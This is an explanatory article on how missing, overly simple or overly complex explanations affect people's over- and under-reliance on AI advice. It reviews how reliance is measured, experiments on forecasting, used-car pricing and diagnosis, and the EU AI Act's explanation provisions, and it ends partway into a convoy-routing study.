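# How people misuse AI advice when explanations are missing, too simple or too complex

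## AI advice, explanations and how misuse is measured

AI advice is a recommendation, prediction or answer that an AI system gives to a person, who may accept or reject it. For example, a shop manager deciding how many umbrellas to order for the autumn might think 800 is enough, while the shop's forecasting software forecasts 1,000. The software may show where its figure came from, such as the average of the last ten autumns or a chart of the factors that raised the forecast, but often it gives no explanation. The manager places the order and is responsible if many of the umbrellas go unsold.

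People also use AI advice in decisions where mistakes do more harm. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a review of research on explanations and AI-assisted decisions, describes child-welfare workers in some American counties who use a risk model to help them decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Investigating an innocent family can do lasting harm to parents and children, and a child can die if a true report is dismissed.

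A person can go wrong with AI advice by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A recurring claim in the research literature links both errors to the explanation. Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues (2022), in *Inhibitors and Enablers to Explainable AI Success*, wrote that giving no explanation, or one that is overly simple or complex, "can result in a severe misuse of agent advice". How well the evidence supports this claim depends a good deal on how researchers define and measure misuse.

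### Misuse and disuse

The word "misuse" has an older and narrower meaning in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used it for over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring a machine properly. They used "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation, and named false alarms as a common cause. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

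Wienrich and colleagues' sentence covers both failures. It follows a passage about users who blindly accept a system's errors and users who reject advice because the explanation seemed too simple. In what follows, "misuse" therefore means either error, not malicious use. The related term "automation bias" refers to the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

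### Estimate, advice, revision

Psychologists worked out one of the two standard experimental designs, the judge-advisor design, to study how people take advice from other people. Researchers later put an AI system in the advisor's place. A participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The distance the participant moves shows how much the advice counted:

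weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the shop manager moves from 800 to 900 after a forecast of 1,000, the weight is 100 / 200 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the manager ignores the forecast and 1 if the manager adopts it.

*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) used this design with 509 online workers. Each participant saw line charts of past demand for ten products and forecast demand for each in the next period. Participants learned only after making all ten forecasts that an algorithm had made forecasts too, which they could use to revise their own. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

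The formula can produce weights below 0 or above 1. If a manager first estimates 800 and the advice is 1,000, a final estimate of 700 gives a weight of −0.5, and a final estimate of 1,100 gives a weight of 1.5. Haubitz and colleagues changed such values to 0 and 1, respectively. They also set the weight to 0 when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. This convention is slightly odd because it gives the same weight to a person who agreed with the algorithm from the start and a person who ignored it.

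Haubitz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave human advice a weight of 20% to 30% and algorithmic advice a weight of 34% to 52%. Whether these weights are too low depends on how good the advice is. In the forecasting experiment, the algorithm gave the best forecast anyone could make from the data, so moving away from it reduced accuracy on average. Low weight therefore meant under-reliance, and over-reliance could not occur. Such an experiment can't show whether an explanation leads people to accept wrong advice.

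### Accepting or rejecting advice that is sometimes wrong

To measure misuse with the accept-or-reject design, researchers choose cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong, and record whether people accept or reject each piece of advice. To study the effect of explanations, they compare people who see only the advice (the AI-only condition) with people who see the same advice with an explanation.

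In an invented example, a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI system that is right on 80 of them. Each question has only two possible answers, so the user is right when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, and wrong otherwise. In the AI-only condition, the user follows 64 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and so gets 64 + 8 = 72 questions right. With explanations, the user follows 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and gets 76 + 4 = 80 questions right.

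| | AI-only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 15 points |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 80 |

With the explanation, over-reliance rose from 60% to 80%. Discrimination, which is how much more often a person follows right advice than wrong advice, fell from 20 percentage points to 15. Judged by the bottom row alone, the explanation would look like a success.

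Accuracy rose because the user followed more advice, 92 pieces compared with 76 before. The AI is right four times in five, so following more of its advice raises expected accuracy even if the user picks which pieces to follow at random. A user who followed 76 pieces at random would expect 65.6 correct answers, and one who followed 92 at random would expect 75.2. Following more advice therefore added 9.6 correct answers, but the user was worse at choosing which advice to follow, which reduced the gain by 1.6.

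The user with explanations also ends up at 80, the same as the AI alone. A user who accepted every piece of advice unread would get the same result, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. If that user had no way to check the advice, accepting all of it would be sensible. Experimenters judge over-reliance in hindsight, so a person can over-rely on the AI even if their decision was reasonable at the time.

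The overall rate at which people follow advice measures misuse no better than accuracy does. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. These people are right in every case if they reject only wrong advice, but in 33.3% of cases if they reject only correct advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on how often people should accept advice, so they usually define over- and under-reliance by whether the advice was correct.

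A more formal way to separate willingness from selection comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Correcting a wrong statement is a hit, and changing a true one is a false alarm. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

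where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A second quantity, the criterion, captures how readily the person intervenes at all. On this account over-reliance is a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is one too strict. The child-welfare case shows why the stakes belong in the definition: the right readiness to override a risk model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

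On the d′ scale, the invented user actually improves, from 0.59 to 0.80, if rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm. d′ converts the rates using the normal curve, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the drop in false alarms from 20% to 5% outweighs the drop in hits from 40% to 20%. Percentage points translate directly into numbers of mistakes, so from here on "discrimination" means the difference in points. A study that gives only a single summary figure, on either scale, still leaves out the two underlying rates, which readers need.

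A real experiment from November 2026, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows a faint version of the same pattern. Natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tested whether the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice depended on whether the advice was right, and found no sign that it did. They warn against treating the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

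### When the person already agrees

The invented user followed 12 wrong answers in the AI-only condition. That need not mean that the user took 12 wrong answers from the AI, because the user may have held the same mistaken view already. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's own first decision matches the advice. Many experiments therefore borrow a step from the judge-advisor design and ask for an answer before they show the advice. When person and AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes:

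- Correct AI reliance: the person starts out wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the person starts out wrong, the AI is right, and the person doesn't switch.
- Correct self-reliance: the person starts out right, the AI is wrong, and the person doesn't switch.
- Over-reliance: the person starts out right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches.

Max Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios from these outcomes in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out both ratios in full. Relative AI reliance is the number of times the person correctly relies on the AI, divided by the number of cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the number of times the person correctly relies on themselves, divided by the number of cases in which the person starts out right and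 the AI is wrong. Both ratios are 100% for a person who always knows when to switch to the AI's answer.

Suppose the invented user, in the AI-only condition, first answers alone and gets 68 questions right: 56 of the 80 on which the AI is right and 12 of the 20 on which it is wrong. The user then switches to the AI's answer in 8 of the 24 disagreements where the AI is right and in 4 of the 12 where it is wrong. The user therefore ends up following 64 of the AI's right answers and 12 of its wrong ones, as in the table. Relative AI reliance is 33% and relative self-reliance is 67%. The user switched one time in three whether the AI was right or wrong, so all 20 points of discrimination came from what the user knew beforehand rather than from skill at judging advice.

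The same user also has three different over-reliance rates. As a share of all wrong advice, the rate is 12 of 20, or 60%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only disagreements in which the AI is wrong, which gives 4 of 12, or 33%. A formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides by all disagreements, which gives 4 of 36, or 11%. Over-reliance rates from different papers can't be meaningfully compared without checking the denominator.

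Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that they measured it in different ways. Ten used the simple definitions based on the final decision, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful. There is more evidence on over-reliance, which 13 of the experiments reported, than on under-reliance, which eight reported. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople, mostly online crowd workers.

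That imbalance matters because under-reliance can be the larger problem. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it was wrong and they had been correct, they switched to its answer in 20% of cases, which gives a discrimination of 14 percentage points. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate too poorly between right and wrong advice and, on the whole, rely on AI advice too little. Some of this reluctance may come from the procedure, because people who have just committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. Outside the laboratory, many people see the advice before they answer.

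Explanations can also move the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features, meaning people took more of the good advice. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation, meaning people gave up more of their own good answers.

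All these measures assume a known correct answer, which conversations with chatbots often lack. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a user who accepts a language model's argument but does not follow its recommendation, so it is unclear whether the user relied on the model. They suggest also looking at results, such as whether the user reached their goal, sometimes days or weeks later. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, in which case "over-reliance" in the sense of following wrong advice has no clear meaning.

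### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Many studies of explanations measure only how much people say they trust a system. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

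Questionnaire answers give some information about behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (r = .425) between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people misuse the advice, because a person can trust a system highly and follow all of its recommendations, including the wrong ones.

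Lee and See's distinction between the calibration and resolution of trust parallels the one between willingness and discrimination. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when it rises and falls with the system's ability. A user who trusts an AI "about 80%" on every question, when the AI is right on 80% of them, may be well calibrated overall and still not know which fifth of the answers to reject.

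### What an explanation contains

Rogha's review adopts a broad definition from earlier work, in which an explanation is an answer to a "why" question about the system's output. Experiments use several kinds. A model-based explanation describes the system as a whole, such as its method or general accuracy. A feature-based explanation shows which parts of the input raised or lowered a particular output, often by highlighting words or drawing bars. An example-based explanation shows similar cases for the user to compare with the current one. A natural-language explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, when the system shows it to the user. Many systems also display a confidence figure, which Berger and colleagues treated as part of the advice.

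A fluent explanation does not necessarily describe how the system reached its output. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. For one group, the researchers had ChatGPT explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive. The prompt contained the verdict, so ChatGPT defended whichever verdict it was given.

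Explanations also differ in how many factors they give and in how much detail. No usable explanation is complete. Rogha cites the argument that a complete account of a deep neural network would have to list every internal parameter and the mathematics behind it, which no user could take in. Someone therefore has to decide what to leave out, and that choice can make an explanation too simple or too complex.

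These words have two meanings in the experiments behind the claim. Wienrich and colleagues varied the amount of explanation. Their participants played a version of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, with an AI agent advising them on whether to accept the bank's offers. One group saw a complex explanation with three sections and eight subsections of figures, another saw a simple one with the same three sections but only three subsections, and a third saw only the advice. The agent and its logic were the same for all three groups.

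Haubitz and colleagues gave participants identical forecasts but told one group that they were averages of the last ten periods and another that they came from a neural network. "Too simple" in this experiment meant that a participant thought the method too crude for the task. A more complex method doesn't always come with a more complex explanation, since a neural network can be described in a line and an average in eight subsections. In this experiment it probably did, because the average took only a sentence and a formula to explain, while participants who learned about the network got its basic principles and the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast.

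## The view that unexplained advice is misused and should be explained

People have little basis for judging advice that comes without an explanation. Suppose a rival shop opened across the road in August, and the forecasting software recommends ordering 1,000 umbrellas as usual. The manager can't tell whether the forecast accounts for the rival, so they can only go by how much they trust the software in general. That trust is the same whether this forecast is right or wrong. People who think AI systems should explain their advice argue that trusting users will therefore accept bad forecasts and distrustful users will reject good ones.

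*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* argues that people need cues that vary from case to case in order to rely on advice appropriately. If they get the same kind of output every time, they have no basis for following it on one occasion and overriding it on the next.

A little arithmetic shows what this costs. If a person follows a share t of all advice, regardless of whether it is right, they follow t of the wrong advice and reject 1 − t of the right advice:

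over-reliance + under-reliance = t + (1 − t) = 1

A person who follows 70% of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, accepts 70% of its errors and rejects 30% of its right answers. If their trust grows until they follow 90%, the rates become 90% and 10%. Changing how much they trust the AI only exchanges one kind of error for the other. The two rates add up to less than 100% only when the person follows right advice more often than wrong advice, and each percentage point of that gap lowers the total by one point.

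People are rarely this helpless, because they usually know something about the case themselves. The invented user in the previous section had a discrimination of 20 points without any explanation. But people who compare advice with their own opinion mainly reject the advice they disagree with. That works badly when the AI has detected something they missed, which is when advice is most valuable.

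An explanation is supposed to fill this gap. If the software shows that 1,000 is the average of the last ten autumns, the manager can see that the figures don't account for the rival and order fewer umbrellas. This works only if the explanation is accurate and reveals the flaw, and the manager knows about the rival. A fluent paragraph in favour of 1,000 umbrellas would not help. A confidence figure might help without giving any grounds, if it is lower when the forecast is more likely to be wrong. The argument from opacity is therefore a stronger case against bare advice than for explanations in particular.

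### Grounds for contesting a decision

The people affected by a decision have a separate reason to want it explained. A bank's AI system might recommend refusing a loan because it has the wrong income on file. An applicant who learns only that the bank refused can complain, but can't point to the mistake. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. BEUC wants explanations to cover the purpose of the system, the specific data used, and how that data led to the outcome.

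Applicants would need explanations to get mistakes corrected even if explanations didn't reduce the number of mistakes the bank's loan officers made. For this argument to hold, the explanation must describe what actually produced the decision, because a plausible reason written afterwards could lead the applicant to dispute the wrong thing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, reflects both arguments in its provisions on "high-risk" systems. These systems fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on regulated products that may contain AI, such as medical devices.

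| Provision | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. | Same dates as Article 13 |
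| Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. | In force since 2 August 2026, but with little or no practical effect yet |

Article 13 resembles the argument from opacity because it is based on the idea that people must understand the output to use it well. But it does not require an explanation with every piece of advice, and much of the information it does require goes in the system's instructions for use. Article 14 warns about over-reliance but not under-reliance.

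The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, along with most other rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then, and the rest were still in development.

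Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For regulated products, the European Commission can also limit the duties where other EU law protects people at least as well.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the explanation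 as a foundation for exercising one's rights, which is the argument that people need explanations to contest decisions. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

That last limit may matter a lot. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, written shortly before the Act was adopted, the new right adds less if the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already contains a right to explanation. The commentary argues that the new right can still be useful.

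People probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk places it in Chapter IX of the Act, which the 2026 regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On a literal reading, the right covers no systems until then.

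### Explaining the price of a used car

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* hypothesizes that explanations increase appropriate reliance, for the reasons given in the argument from opacity. In its experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high. Each judged 16 real listings, with photographs and technical details, taken from a German website in June 2026. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers.

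The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. For each car, the researchers asked it for three separate verdicts: one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both together. Each verdict came with a short written explanation. The researchers then chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right for exactly 75% of the cars.

All participants saw the overall verdict. One group of 60 saw nothing else. A second group also saw the separate verdicts from photographs and specifications, a third also saw an explanation of the overall verdict, and a fourth saw all three verdicts with an explanation of each. The rates below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of the decisions.

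| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

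Here "appropriate reliance" means the share of correct decisions. It was 5.1 points higher with the fullest display than with the overall verdict alone, but discrimination was only 1.3 points higher. Participants followed 74% of all advice with the fullest display and 65% with the verdict alone. Because the AI was right three times in four, following that much more advice at random would have raised the share of correct decisions by about 4.6 points.

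The effect of explanations alone is a little more favourable to the view. The two groups with explanations followed about 67 more pieces of right advice and 11 more pieces of wrong advice than the two groups without, out of 1,920 decisions on each side. If participants had followed more advice without regard to whether it was right, they would have added about three right pieces for every wrong one, but the actual ratio was about six to one. The difference is small enough to be chance, though the experiment can't rule out that explanations made participants slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

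Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, less than the 3.7 points the experiment was large enough to detect reliably. The gain was significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = .025), which could detect only an improvement, but would have been borderline in a two-sided test.

Every group also did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 75%. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance, so almost anything that made the advice more persuasive would have helped. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, more persuasive advice could have lowered their accuracy.

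The separate verdicts gave participants a cue that varied from case to case, which is what they need according to the argument from opacity. When participants could see that the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, they followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When they could see that the verdicts conflicted, their behaviour barely changed.

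But the researchers had made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't show whether the advice was right. Participants couldn't have discovered this, because nobody told them which of their answers were correct. A cue can help people judge advice only if it varies with whether the advice is right and they know that it does. In a system where conflicting verdicts do signal mistakes, people might learn to use them, but this experiment couldn't test that.

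### Explanations matched to trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested the claim that people fall back on general trust. In one part of the study, 20 doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients, choosing from four possible conditions. They gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 laypeople did the same with science questions. The AI's confidence figures matched its accuracy for the doctors and one lay group, but were too high for the other lay group.

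The results fit the argument well. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. When the AI was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower trust. Across the three groups, the correlation between trust level and how often people switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations use averages for each trust level, which hide much of the variation between individuals. People also weren't assigned to trust or distrust the AI, so those with low trust may have differed in other ways.

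Rejecting the AI's advice was sometimes reasonable. The AI was right about 71% of the time, while doctors working alone were right 74% of the time. Whether the simulated AI was right did not depend on how hard the case was. When the two disagreed, the doctor's first answer would therefore have been right slightly more often than the AI's.

The researchers then tried adding explanations based on how much a person trusted the AI. When trust was 4 or lower, the system added a supporting explanation, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for the system's answer in three or four sentences. Under-reliance at low trust fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI, and final accuracy improved by 10% to 19%. When trust was 9 or 10, the system instead added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance at high trust fell by 10% to 23%.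 Using both kinds in the same session worked better overall than using either alone.

Another experiment replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and gave science questions to two groups of 30 people. The explanations came from the model's own reasoning, and each counter-explanation came from an attempt at the same question in which the model had reached the other answer.

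| When trust was low or high | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both rates (low and high trust together) | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These figures cover only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The fall in the sum means that discrimination rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points, by the arithmetic at the start of this section. That is considerably better than any result in the used-car experiment.

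The explanations may not account for the whole benefit. In the experiments with the simulated AI, people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. A 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so part of the benefit may have come from having time to think. Everyone also saw a confidence figure, and the extra time may have led people to pay more attention to it.

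The study also gives little support to the simplest version of the view, that a system should explain all its advice. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation every time were less accurate than doctors who saw none. On science questions with the well-calibrated AI, constant explanations increased under-reliance when trust was low. The researchers suspect that people who always saw explanations came across many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

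Matching explanations to trust would be difficult outside the laboratory. The system had a measure of trust only because people rated their trust after every question, just after learning whether the AI was right. The researchers also tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of each session, without these ratings, but none reliably identified when trust was low or high.

The two studies support this view mainly with evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance. The used-car buyers followed more correct advice when it came with reasons, and so did people who had begun to distrust the AI. There is much less evidence that reasons in favour of the advice help people catch its errors. The used-car buyers caught no more errors with explanations than without, and in the trust study, pauses and arguments against the advice produced the clearest reductions in over-reliance.

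## The view that there is a right amount of explanation

Explaining every piece of advice can backfire, as it did for the doctors whose system argued for each of its diagnoses. Some researchers conclude that people need a moderate amount of explanation. People given too little have to guess whether the advice is sound, and so do people given more than they can take in. The best amount depends on the user, since a detail that helps an expert may confuse a beginner.

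One line about the ten-year average is enough to show the shop manager that the forecast ignores the new rival. A forty-page printout of daily sales and rainfall contains the same information, but a manager with five minutes to place the order may not find it.

Supporters of this view often draw on cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. According to *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), the load depends on the volume of information, how many elements a person must consider at once, and how those elements affect each other. The manager can check a list of ten past sales figures one at a time. A three-line explanation is harder to follow if the effect of the price depends on the weather and the effect of the weather depends on the month. Prior knowledge also affects the load, because an experienced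 manager takes in "seasonal average" as a single idea, while a new assistant has to work out what it includes.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes complaints from practice that users often read only the first sentence of a long text and that too much explanation leads to "more confusion, not less". It suggests showing a short explanation first and letting users open further layers. These complaints show that people dislike long explanations, but not that they make worse decisions after seeing one.

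Too much explanation could lead to under-reliance or over-reliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people took less advice when it was harder to process, which is under-reliance if the advice is right. But a tired user could just as easily skip the explanation and accept the advice, even when it is wrong. In both cases, the person stops using the explanation and falls back on their general level of trust. The view therefore predicts that people will get better at telling right advice from wrong as the amount of explanation increases, and then get worse, but it doesn't predict whether overloaded people will follow more advice or less. To test this, researchers need to compare at least three amounts of explanation and include some advice they know is wrong.

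### Where the "severe misuse" claim comes from

Wienrich and colleagues cite no source for their sentence about "severe misuse of agent advice". The sentence opens a short summary of earlier research, so any support has to come from the literature review before it. That review relies on two sources for explanations that are too simple or too complex, a magazine article and a working paper from the University of Cologne.

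The article, MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), warns that too much transparency can lead to information overload. Its one piece of evidence is a 2018 study of non-experts, in which Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, found that a transparent model could make it harder for people to detect and correct the model's mistakes. This is the closest either source comes to showing that too much explanation causes misuse.

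The article then describes a study in which Vaughan's team asked 11 AI professionals at Microsoft to use two popular tools that chart an overview of a machine-learning model. The model was trained on income data from the 1994 US census. The charts sometimes helped the professionals spot missing data. More often, the professionals misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some couldn't say what the charts showed. They became more willing to deploy the model, even when the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion.

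Wienrich and colleagues cite this article for the claim that people may over-trust an AI system or misunderstand its results when explanations are oversimplified. But the article does not identify simplicity as the cause, and it describes no comparison between simpler and more detailed charts. If trained professionals couldn't say what a chart showed, the chart may have been too difficult for them. They were also judging whether a whole model was fit for use, not whether to follow one piece of advice.

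The working paper is a demand-forecasting study by Haubitz and colleagues. They conclude that when an algorithm seems too simple, this "severely harms the use" of its advice, meaning that people use it less. They found no significant harm when people thought the algorithm too complex. Wienrich and colleagues' review describes these results as if they were about explanations, but the study was about how simple or complex people thought the algorithm was. The review's summary sentence also treats the two extremes alike, although the study found significant harm only when the algorithm seemed too simple. The review's phrase "severe misuse" may echo the working paper's wording, but using advice less is misuse only if the advice is good, as it was in that experiment.

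The evidence on missing explanations is more general. The review cites several works for the finding that people trust and accept an agent's advice more when the agent justifies it. This implies that people accept unexplained advice less often, which could mean more under-reliance or less over-reliance.

| Part of the claim | Evidence in the review | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | People accept advice more when an agent justifies it | Less use of advice, whether right or wrong |
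| Too simple | Haubitz and colleagues: people used advice less when the algorithm seemed too simple | Under-reliance, if the same holds for explanations |
| Too simple | MIT Technology Review: professionals misread and over-trusted charts | Over-reliance, if the charts were too simple |
| Too complex | MIT Technology Review: transparency made a model's mistakes harder to catch | Over-reliance |
| Too complex | Haubitz and colleagues: no significant effect when the algorithm seemed too complex | No clear misuse |

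The evidence in the table comes from different tasks, people and kinds of explanation. Only the Cologne paper calls an effect severe, and that effect is the underuse of good advice. The sources give reasons to think explanations can contribute to both errors, but they don't show that misuse is severe at both extremes and lower in between.

### The *Deal or No Deal* experiment

Wienrich and colleagues' experiment compared no explanation with a simple and a complex one, using the game *Deal or No Deal*. The player chooses a closed suitcase that contains between $1 and $1 million, then opens others to reveal their contents. From time to time the bank offers to buy the player's suitcase, usually for less than the average of the sums still in play, and the player can sell or carry on. An agent advised players on each offer, based on that average, the bank's usual behaviour and the likely size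 of the next offer.

The analysis covered 90 people, nearly three-quarters of them university students. They played three practice games alone and then four with the agent. People who saw the complex explanation reported more trust in the agent than those who saw the simple one or none (p = 0.03). The difference was mainly in affective trust, which covers faith in the agent and personal commitment to it. Cognitive trust, which covers how reliable, competent and understandable the agent seemed, did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

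The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected advice or in how well they felt they understood the explanations. The explanations may still have affected behaviour, because an experiment with 90 people in three groups can easily miss a moderate effect.

Even a clear difference in rejections would not have shown misuse. The researchers counted the games in which a player rejected advice at least once, so a player who rejected it once counted the same as one who rejected it at every offer. They also did not score whether the rejected advice was right, which would be hard to do in this game. Suppose two suitcases are left, one with $1,000 and the other with $100,000, and the bank offers $45,000. The average is $50,500, so an agent that goes by averages might advise the player to refuse the offer. A player who prefers a certain $45,000 can reject that advice without making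 a mistake, whichever suitcase holds the larger sum.

There was no clear sign of overload in the experiment either. People who saw the complex explanation reported more effort, but their overall workload was, if anything, slightly lower. They were not under time pressure and could open sections of the explanation as needed. Wienrich and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry might take in much less of a complex explanation. A longer explanation might also have overloaded these players, since eight short subsections of figures may not be much for students with time to spare.

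There was little evidence that the best amount of explanation depended on the user. The effect of the explanation on overall trust and on rejections did not vary significantly with age, gender or confidence in the subject, including statistics. People who thought the agent more intelligent trusted it more and rejected its advice less often, and perceived intelligence predicted trust better than the explanation did. But people rated the agent's intelligence after the games, so trusting it may have led them to rate it as more intelligent.

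### Rerouting a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory, reports a better test. The researchers predicted that some access to an agent's reasoning would reduce complacency, but that even more access would overload people and make them complacent again. They measured complacency by how often people accepted wrong advice, so their measure captures over-reliance.

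In each of two experiments, 60 people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the route, such as a sniper or dense fog, and messages from a commander confirmed some dangers and reported that others had cleared. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested detours, which participants could accept or reject. Over three missions it made 18 suggestions, 12 right and 6 wrong. At the same time, participants had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from the commander.

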